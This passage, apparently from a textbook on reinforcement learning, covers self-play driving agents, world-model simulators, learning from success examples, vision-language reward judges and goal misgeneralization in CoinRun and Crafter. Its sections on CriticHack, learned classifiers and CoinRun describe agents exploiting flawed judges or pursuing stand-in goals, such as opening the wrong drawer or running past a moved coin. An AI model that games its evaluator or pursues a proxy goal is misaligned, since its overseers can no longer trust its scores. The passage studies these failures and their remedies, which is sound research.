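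Half an hour of human driving covers few situations, and the anchor policies drove much worse than the agents that trained with them. The agents' skill must therefore come mostly from self-play, while the human data steers them towards one of the many driving styles that would earn the same reward. Their knowledge of driving customs comes from the added penalty, not from the reward function or the map.

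This also shows a limit of NOMAD. The 30 minutes came from the same dataset as the test scenes, so that anchor could pass on the habits of the drivers the policy would meet. NOMAD's anchor learned from drivers in Boston, so it can keep the policy's driving broadly human but has no information about how people in Singapore merge or give way. The NOMAD team lists local driving culture among the things a map doesn't capture.

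### Generating the scene with a video model

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, produces an interactive scene from a text description. According to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, it runs at 24 frames per second, keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes, and lets the user change events by typing. It is a world model that serves as the agent's environment rather than as part of the agent. An agent trained in it therefore learns from the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

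In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 adapted for driving. Most driving simulators that learn from data are trained only on recordings from a company's own cars. Genie 3 had already learned from an enormous and varied collection of videos, and Waymo wanted to use that knowledge to simulate events its cars rarely or never encounter. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lorry blocking the road and an elephant.

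Further training taught the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ordinary video contains no such measurements. Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- Driving actions determine where the simulated car goes, so engineers can replay a recorded drive and ask what would have happened if the car had not given way.
- A scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
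- Text changes the weather or the time of day, or describes a whole new scene.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

Waymo compares its World Model with simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images. Their reconstructions break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera recorded the street from there. The Waymo World Model generates the missing views and keeps them looking realistic, which makes its mistakes harder to notice.

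Waymo's announcement supports the model only with demonstrations, which are videos and three-dimensional lidar scenes. It gives no figures for how closely the generated data match real recordings, or for how much the simulations improve its cars' driving. The cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then, but that record reflects the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much this model contributed.

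If the simulated car follows the route of a recorded drive, engineers can compare the generated images and distances with the recorded ones, but if it takes another route, they have no record of how the other drivers would have reacted. Waymo says that starting from dashcam footage gives the greatest realism and factual accuracy, but the model still has to infer distances, since an ordinary dashcam doesn't measure them. Checking the simulated elephant would require lidar recordings of elephants near roads.

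Generated scenes can also change when they shouldn't. Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, adds sound. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported in October that it was open only to selected testers. Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in it can drift over time, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*. The article gives the hypothetical example of a castle that gains a tower while the visitor is round the corner. Such drift would matter a great deal for an agent like StreetLearn's courier, which was rewarded for remembering streets that never changed. In a city that drifts, remembering a landmark is less useful, so training would give the agent less reason to do it.

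### When a model also sets the task and the score

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and trained it first on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor in the games it had trained on. Without this training, Gemini succeeded on only 3 to 7% of the tasks, so general knowledge of the world was not enough to play these games well.

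The team then let the agent practise in unfamiliar environments without further human examples. One copy of Gemini looks at the scene and proposes a task. The agent attempts it, and another copy of Gemini watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and on how directly it went about it. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement of the project, calls the score an "estimated reward", which is a fair description. (The next section looks at learned judges of success more generally.)

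The team tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and in scenes from Genie 3. In ASKA they started with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the Gemini judge that scored both the agent and the people had also provided the scores used to train the agent. Training on a judge's scores tends to raise those scores, even if the agent's play doesn't improve as much.

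Another test in ASKA is more convincing. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini proposed, people gave it instructions to guide it through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. A lenient judge could not have produced this result, because the game's own rules determine whether the agent has the materials and whether the shelter gets built.

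In the Genie 3 experiment, the team used urban scenes for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. After training, scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The team presents this as a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

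The gain in the natural scenes shows that the agent had not simply memorised the urban ones. It doesn't show that what the agent learned is true outside Genie 3, because the same video model produced both sets of scenes and the same judge scored them. Suppose the video model tended to produce a mushroom whenever someone had wandered for long enough. The agent would learn to wander, the judge would detect a mushroom in the video, and the score would rise in both training and testing. There is no evidence that Genie 3 does this, but we couldn't tell from these scores if it did.

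The team checked the judge mainly against people, adjusting its instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recorded attempts. This helps correct errors in the score but not in the scene, because human viewers see the same generated video. To test the scene, the team would have to try the agent in an environment with fixed rules. They could train it only in Genie 3 and then measure its progress in a game like ASKA or on a robot.

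### Carrying a policy over to real camera images

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small balls. They taught the agent to interpret real streets in terms of these simple shapes instead of making the simulator look realistic. Gigapixel is about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that reconstructs real scenes from recordings.

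Training had three stages:

1. A small teacher network learned to drive by self-play in much the same way as Gigaflow's agents, receiving the positions of nearby objects as numbers.
2. A larger student network, which saw only the drawn images, controlled all the cars and learned to plan the same paths as the teacher in whatever situations it got into.
3. The team matched real photographs with drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the student that plans and retrained only the part that processes images, until a photograph produced nearly the same internal activity and the same plan as its drawing.

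No stage used a human driver's path as the right answer, although pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights followed recordings. The team compared the results with networks of the same design that had learned by imitating people. HUGSIM lets the policy drive through its reconstructed scenes, and NAVSIM-v2 scores planned paths, including some from positions off the recorded route. Higher scores are better on both:

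| Network and training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among 64 paths, imitation | 35.7 | 48.3 |
| Chooses among 64 paths, self-play | 38.5 | 50.1 |
| Produces one path, imitation | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Produces one path, self-play | 33.2 | 29.5 |

Self-play's advantage is small for the stronger design and disappears in some conditions. In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause crashes, the imitation policy scored 32.5 and the self-play policy 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation policy tended to drive fast and so outran its attackers, while the self-play policy yielded and got stuck. Across all scenes, the imitation policy collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play policy. On NAVSIM-v2, an imitation policy with extra simulated practice at recovering from bad positions scored 54.7, higher than both.

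In the third stage, the single-path network's HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when the team dropped the requirement that photographs and drawings produce similar internal activity, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change. This is some evidence that what the planner had learned among boxes was useful in scenes made from real recordings, provided that the images reached it in the form it had trained on. It supports the claim that some of an agent's knowledge holds outside its simulator, but only for things that the boxes represent. The drawings contain no debris, weather or changes of light, so the planner could not have learned from them how to drive on a wet road.

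These tests use real camera recordings, but the car's movements and the reactions of other vehicles are still simulated. They are also simulated in the tests of NOMAD and of the agents trained with 30 minutes of human data. The NOMAD team explicitly does not claim that its policies are ready for the road, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* calls transfer to real driving an open question.

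## Examples of success in place of a reward formula

A driving simulator can calculate rewards because it stores the position of every car. A robot that works from camera images has no such record, and nobody has an easy formula for whether a table is clear. Showing what a clear table looks like is much easier. In example-based control, the user gives the agent success examples, which are states where the task is complete, instead of a reward function. The user doesn't need to know how the robot could do the task, and can set up the examples in ways the robot couldn't.

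Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) developed recursive classification of examples (RCE), a method that learns from examples of success, in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. RCE learns Q-values directly from the examples, whereas earlier methods first learned a reward function from them and then trained an agent on it.

### Reading a classifier's odds as a Q-value

The agent's aim is to maximise the probability of future success:

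P(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the average of [h(s₀) + γh(s₁) + γ²h(s₂) + …]

Here h(s) is the probability that the task is complete in state s, and s₀ is the present state. The average is over the possible futures if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. If the episode had a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, P would be the probability that the task is complete when it stops. P is also an ordinary Q-value for an agent whose reward in each state is (1 − γ)h(s), but h is unknown.

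RCE gets around this with a classifier, a network that estimates the probability C that an input belongs to the first of two groups. The first group contains state-action pairs that lead to success, and the second contains pairs from all of the agent's experience. Suppose a pair occurs 100 times in that experience and leads to success with probability 0.9. It counts 90 times in the first group and 100 times in the second, so the best possible classifier outputs C = 90/190. The odds, C/(1 − C), are then 90/100 = 0.9, which is the probability of future success.

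The agent doesn't start with a collection of pairs known to lead to success, only with the final states. But P can be split into what happens now and what happens later, and the classifier's odds can stand in for P on both sides:

C(s, a)/(1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ × the average of C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′))

This is Bellman's relation again, with odds as the Q-values and the policy's own next action a′ instead of the best one. The success examples supply the first term on the right, and the classifier's own prediction one step later supplies the second. Training repeats four steps:

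1. Run the current policy for an episode and store every transition.
2. Draw some success examples, let the policy choose an action in each, and train the classifier towards 1 on these pairs, with weight 1 − γ.
3. Draw some stored transitions. For each, let w be the classifier's odds at the next state, and train the classifier on the earlier pair towards γw/(1 + γw), with weight 1 + γw.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher classifier output.

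Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the odds converge when the states fit in a table, and that switching to the action with the highest odds never makes the policy worse.

### A drawer with three positions

Imagine a drawer that can be shut, half open or open. Pulling moves it one position outwards and pushing moves it one position inwards, as far as it will go. The only success example is the open drawer, so let h be 1 there and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. If the agent always pulls after its first action, the odds settle at these values, with the classifier's output in brackets:

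| Drawer | First action: pull | First action: push |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.81 (0.448) | 0.729 (0.422) |
| Half open | 0.9 (0.474) | 0.729 (0.422) |
| Open | 1 (0.5) | 0.91 (0.476) |

Suppose all the odds start at zero. The first pass through the equation raises the odds for pulling on the open drawer to 0.1. The second raises them to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and raises the odds for the half-open drawer to 0.09. The third raises the odds for the shut drawer to 0.081, so the odds spread backwards from success, as value did in the maze.

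The example takes for granted that an open drawer always counts as success. In general, the examples alone don't determine h. By Bayes' rule,

h(s) = (share of the success examples in state s) × (the user's overall rate of success) / (how often the user is in state s)

and the agent doesn't know the last two quantities. RCE assumes that the user visits each state as often as the agent does. Suppose a person tidies things onto shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly moves near the floor. High shelves are then common among the examples but rare in the robot's experience, so the robot will rate them as more successful than low ones, even if they are much harder for it to reach.

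The training steps also leave out the overall rate of success, and this omission multiplies all the odds by the same constant. If the drawer is open in a third of the agent's experience, every entry in the table comes out three times as large. The odds are then no longer probabilities, but the ranking of actions doesn't change.

The division also makes a success state count for less as the agent visits it more. In a navigation test with two groups of success examples, an agent trained on a fixed set of experience went straight to the nearer group. When it instead kept collecting new experience with its current policy, it learned to visit both.

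### How well it works

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated tasks, with 200 success examples for each. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box and move an object between bins, and a robot hand had to open a door and hammer in a nail. RCE did better than every comparison method on all seven. On several tasks, including moving the object between bins and hammering the nail, no other method made any progress. The closest competitor was SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for everything else. It made progress on only the two easiest tasks. RCE learned to open the drawer about as well with one example as with 200, but it needed about 20 examples to do the same for pushing.

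In a test with camera images, the arm had to reach an object whose size changed from one episode to the next. It could never exactly reproduce a state from the examples, but it still learned the task. RCE and all the other methods failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks.

In later tests by Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), reported in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, the ranking reversed, and SQIL almost always beat RCE. This may be partly because the 2021 version of SQIL used the usual Q-value update and also didn't look ten steps ahead as well as one when setting training targets, as RCE did. Looking ten steps ahead had improved RCE substantially on two of the three tasks where Eysenbach and colleagues tested it. The 2021 comparison is therefore weak evidence that the recursive equation itself is better.

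Ablett and colleagues then added examples of simpler skills, such as reaching and grasping, for the agent to practise while learning the main task. With 50 examples per skill or task, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, neither of which it learned with SQIL alone.

### States that only look successful

In the older approach, the designer first trains a classifier to tell success examples from other states, then uses its output as the reward. In the simplest version, the other states come from an agent that acts at random, and the classifier stays fixed afterwards. A trained agent soon reaches states that a random agent never does, and the classifier's output may be high there even when the agent hasn't succeeded. Training then rewards the agent for reaching those states, just as it can reward an agent for exploiting a glitch in a simulator.

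*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy known as VICE, which retrains the classifier after each round, using states from the current policy as negatives. If the agent finds a state that merely looks successful, that state joins the negatives and its score falls.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. With a fixed classifier, it finished 2.7 to 3.9 metres from the goal on average, depending on how the designers defined success over time. With VICE, it finished about 0.6 metres away, closer than the 1.0 to 1.6 metres achieved by an agent rewarded for actually being in the goal region. That true reward is zero until the robot arrives, whereas a classifier's output can rise gradually on the way. There were only five runs of each, and the results varied a lot. In a simple maze, however, the true reward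 worked best.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that the basic version of VICE needs success examples that include an action as well as a state, which is an unnatural thing to ask of a user. RCE lets the policy fill in the action. It also uses a version of VICE's remedy, with the agent's stored experience as the negative examples.

Even without a separate reward classifier, errors in the Q-values can mislead the agent. Ablett and colleagues found that when an agent practised several skills, its estimates for unfamiliar states could rise above those for the success examples. This can't be right, because no state should be worth more than one in which the task is already complete. The agents headed for the overvalued states anyway. One grasped two blocks at once instead of stacking them, and another nearly inserted the wrong block into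 a slot. The remedy was a penalty on any Q-value above the average value of the success examples:

penalty = λ × (max(0, Q(s, a) − average value of the examples))²

The experiments used λ = 10, but 1 and 100 worked equally well. The penalty fixed the problem in the block tasks and made no difference in the easier tasks. RCE wouldn't benefit from this penalty because its training targets never exceed the targets for the examples.

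### What the examples leave open

Success examples show an agent what outcome to reach but not how to reach it. In the simulated hammer task, agents learned to throw the hammer at the nail, and in the door task they hit the handle without grasping it. Ablett and colleagues expected that such behaviour would almost certainly damage a real environment. They got more careful behaviour by changing the simulated environment so that the hand moved in small steps from its current position, rather than to whatever absolute position the agent requested.

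Full demonstrations show how to reach the goal, but adding them made performance worse in these experiments, probably because the agent then gets the same reward for reaching a state halfway through a demonstration as for finishing.

Success examples also leave side effects unspecified. For one of RCE's image tasks, clearing an object off a table, Eysenbach and colleagues made the success examples by deleting the object from the simulated scene. The examples show an empty table but not where the object should go. In a kitchen, sweeping the plates onto the floor would match such examples as well as putting them away.

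Features that all the examples share create a further ambiguity. In the drawer examples for RCE, the drawer is open and the gripper is touching the handle. An agent can't tell from these whether the user wants an open drawer, a hand on the handle, or both. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, but examples with the gripper elsewhere would. (The same ambiguity arises in CoinRun, a video game discussed in the next section.) Results on small numbers of examples are therefore easy to misread. *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (2023) reports that its method did as well with 1 success example as with 200, and that a policy can pick out what several examples have in common. An agent given a single example may score well on a test, but it can't tell from that example which features matter.

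### Training towards a single goal state

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave their agent only one goal state, such as a peg in a hole, with no reward, demonstrations or easier goals. The agent tried to reach that goal in every training episode.

The method learns two lists of numbers, φ(s, a) for a state and action and ψ(f) for a possible future state. Training makes the two lists match when f really came later in the same episode, and not when f came from elsewhere. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results then gives

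φ(s, a) · ψ(f) = ln(probability of reaching f later from s and a / how common f is overall)

and the policy chooses actions that make this number large for the goal.

A random policy never succeeded at any of three robot tasks in 600,000 episodes of each. The single-goal agent first put a lid on a box after an average of 3,197 episodes, moved a block between bins after 9,329 and inserted a peg after 15,895. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. It also did better than agents that practised on a range of easier goals or received a hand-designed reward. In the bin task, the goal state again did not specify how to move the block, and one training run produced an agent that flicked it over the side while another produced an agent that lifted it gently.

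This method's estimates cover every state the agent might reach, while RCE's odds concern one outcome, so the estimates contain more information about how the environment behaves. But they aren't a transition function, because they combine many future steps and depend on the policies used to collect the experience.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explored so well. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues found that the agent heads for states whose ψ resembles the goal's. At first, this is true of nearly all states. When the agent visits a region without finding the goal, training makes the ψ of that region's states less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on. After the agent reaches the goal, the ψ of states along the successful route becomes more similar to the goal's.

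They tested this by editing the representation. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch of floor the same ψ as the goal. The agent often detoured to the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's ψ, the agent avoided it and found another route. These edits are good evidence that the agent acts on the resemblance, and they show that even without a faulty reward classifier, it can pursue a state that only resembles its goal.

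### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can judge success from a video and a written instruction, without task-specific examples. Gemini did this for SIMA 2. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model rated the robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with human-checked labels. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.91. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across sets of videos.

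Robot datasets contain few failures, so RoboReward creates artificial ones by pairing videos of successful runs with instructions that the robot had not carried out, and by cutting other videos short. A small model trained on the resulting data, RoboReward 8B, had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of the models tested. In a smaller version, leaving out the artificial failures raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45.

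The researchers then used the judges to train a real robot arm. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

More accurate judges produced better robots here, and Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. But a judge's average accuracy can hide a specific blind spot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies to open the middle one of several drawers while the upper drawer stood partly open. They used RoboReward 8B and another judge, Robometer, and counted how often the policies failed at the task but opened the upper drawer further instead. They also tested some of the policies on a real robot without more training:

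| Source of the reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| The simulator's own record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer, other drawers put back | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

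Someone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training with either judge had worked. Robometer also looks accurate by the usual measure, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, that falls to 54%, little better than chance. RoboReward 8B has the same weakness, even though its training included videos with mismatched instructions.

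Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy:

new probability of a run ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average for all runs was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training therefore increased both. Nothing in this reward required the policy to learn which drawer the instruction meant.

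Researchers can check the rule before training by scoring a few hundred runs of the initial policy. It correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine cases, seven of them in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong block, and training raised the rate of that failure from 20% to 69%.

The last row of the table shows the team's remedy. After each simulated run, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the scene again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then brought neither reward nor penalty, so a policy could still open the upper drawer on its way to the middle one and receive full reward.

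## Two game-playing agents and what they took the reward to depend on

An agent that learns from success examples can't tell which of their common features the user cares about. This problem remains even when the reward formula is correct. If a coin always lies at the end of a level, an agent rewarded only for the coin gets just as much reward by learning to reach the end. An agent in the platform game CoinRun learned to do this, and ran past the coin when researchers moved it. In the survival game Crafter, where objects appear in many combinations, another agent learned some of the conditions under which an object brings reward. It also learned to end its episodes by walking into lava because of its reward function.

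### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and the only coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles and enemies that kill on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of them and can't succeed by memorising a few.

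In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin. The agent saw the current screen and had no memory. Its network produced a policy and a value function, called the critic. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy, but the policy doesn't use them to choose actions.

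For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal during training.

The agent's raw score understates the failure, because the coin is often in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent died or got stuck less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested whether the coin mattered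 by making it invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the visible coin seemed to have some effect, since their agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

### What the value function responded to

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

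They then changed the wall at the end of the level so that the character could walk through it. The critic's estimate was typically highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The character walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas a policy that pursued the critic's highest estimates would have stopped beside it. The policy had learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "be next to the end wall". The policy and critic of a single agent can therefore learn different stand-ins for what brings reward, and in this case neither stand-in was the coin.

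Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one or when it offers more frequent guidance. The second reason may explain what happened in another of their games. An agent in a maze collects keys to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them nearly always helped. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

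### Separating a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent can also fail in new conditions because it no longer does anything sensible. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path that an agent takes:

P_agent(path) = the sum over reward functions R of P(path | R) × the prior probability of R

P_device(path) = the sum over fixed rules d of P(path | d) × the prior probability of d

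P_agent is the probability of the path if it was produced by something pursuing a goal, whatever the goal may be. P_device is its probability if it was produced by a fixed rule that reacts to what lies ahead. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if P_agent is larger than P_device on average and the agent's reward in the new conditions is low. In a test on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, P_agent was millions of times larger than P_device when the path led efficiently to the goal's old position. P_device was somewhat larger when the path wandered at random.

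The calculation becomes impractical in a game like CoinRun, where nobody can list the possible goals. The definition also doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. Without this requirement, an agent that had never learned to reach some of the coins could count as having the wrong goal.

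### How much variation training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and more variation helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

But 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the substitute required different behavior. In one, a piece of cheese usually lay in the top left corner. The agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. A version of the keys and chests game also needed about 10%. In the third game, where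 the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Including a few levels where the cheese is away from the corner may not teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and 1% of levels are like this. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, because in the other 99% running to the corner earns as much as seeking the cheese. If training stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it may produce that agent.

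Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore had a program look for levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret in that level, so the program selects more such levels, however rare they are. When the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the underlying levels, every version of this method taught the agent to go to the cheese. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best return exactly, worked at every nonzero share the team tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

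In practice, the program usually has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts. In the keys and chests game, the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce, so the program underestimated the best return, and the level-editing method did worse than random sampling. The approach also assumes that the designers can generate the revealing levels and that the reward function is right in them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

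### Which feature an agent settles on

When training leaves the goal ambiguous, the goal an agent learns depends on the network's inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result, so neither preference is a general rule.

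The choices were still far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs were then tested on the rest, and in 89.7% of those they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training had not required such a consistent ranking. Agents also continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features, so reversing the order of training could change the final ranking. The features an agent treats as rewarding can therefore reflect its training history as well as its latest reward function.

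Another response is to get a little more information after training. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent collect images, without any reward, from 50 levels with moved coins. Their proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person picked the correct one from two pictures. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and went back for coins it had passed. An agent that tried to satisfy both candidates, with no human choice, got the coin in 65.42%. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent can instead ask a supervisor for help when a measure of its uncertainty is high. This can work only if moving the coin makes the agent uncertain, which isn't guaranteed for a network that hardly responds to the coin.

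### Crafter and its 22 one-time rewards

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Hafner (2021) introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* to test many abilities in one environment. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 squares with forests, lakes, caves and lava. The player sees only an area nine squares wide and seven high. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, fend off zombies and skeletons, and make tools.

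The game has 22 achievements, and many depend on others. The player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. It needs wood, coal and iron, and a table and furnace nearby, to make that pickaxe. It can mine iron only with a stone pickaxe, and stone only with a wooden one. The player receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeating it. It also receives 0.1 for each health point it regains and −0.1 for each it loses, and its health can't exceed nine points.

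Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on a faster version of Crafter with the same algorithm Langosco and colleagues used. The agent received the contents of each visible square as symbols instead of an image, and had no memory. After 10 billion steps it completed about 20 achievements per episode. Human experts in Hafner's tests had an average return of 14.3, though they saw only the images and had far less practice. The agent had trouble with just two achievements. It mined a diamond in 35% of the 10,000 episodes the researchers recorded for their tests, and ate a ripe plant in about a fifth.

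### Changing one feature of a state

Naderi and colleagues then applied counterfactual tests to the critic, comparing its value estimates where the Tartu team's stop-line test had compared actions.

For the diamond test, the researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent was holding an iron pickaxe and was about to mine its first diamond of the episode. They made four versions of each state, with or without the pickaxe and with either the diamond or stone in its place. An agent that associated diamonds with reward but knew nothing about tools would value a diamond equally with or without the pickaxe. The researchers expected the version with both diamond and pickaxe to have the highest value. They excluded 21 states in which the agent had enough materials to make another pickaxe, since it could then have earned the reward even after losing the first one.

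They ran similar tests for other objects. In the last two rows of the table, "low" means a health of 2 out of 9 and a food or drink level of 0 out of 9.

| What the researchers changed | Expected result | States | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in view, iron pickaxe in hand | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron in view, stone pickaxe in hand | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
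| Plant ripe or unripe | Higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water in view, drink level, health | Water adds most value when drink and health are low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Cows in view, food level, health | Cows add most value when food and health are low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

A random ranking would put the right version of the diamond state first only a quarter of the time, but the critic could also pass this test without learning that the pickaxe and the diamond work together. If it simply added 0.3 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe, the four versions would get values of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the one with both would still come first. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it, which the published percentage doesn't show. The critic probably doesn't just add fixed amounts, because carrying more items generally lowers its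 estimates, but the result is still less conclusive than 95.6% suggests.

The water and food tests avoid this weakness because they compare how much the resource adds in different conditions. In 98.5% of states, water added more value at low health when the agent's drink level was also low. With the drink level at zero, water added more value at low health than at full health in 85.6% of states. So the critic had learned that water matters more to a thirsty player and, somewhat less reliably, to one close to death.

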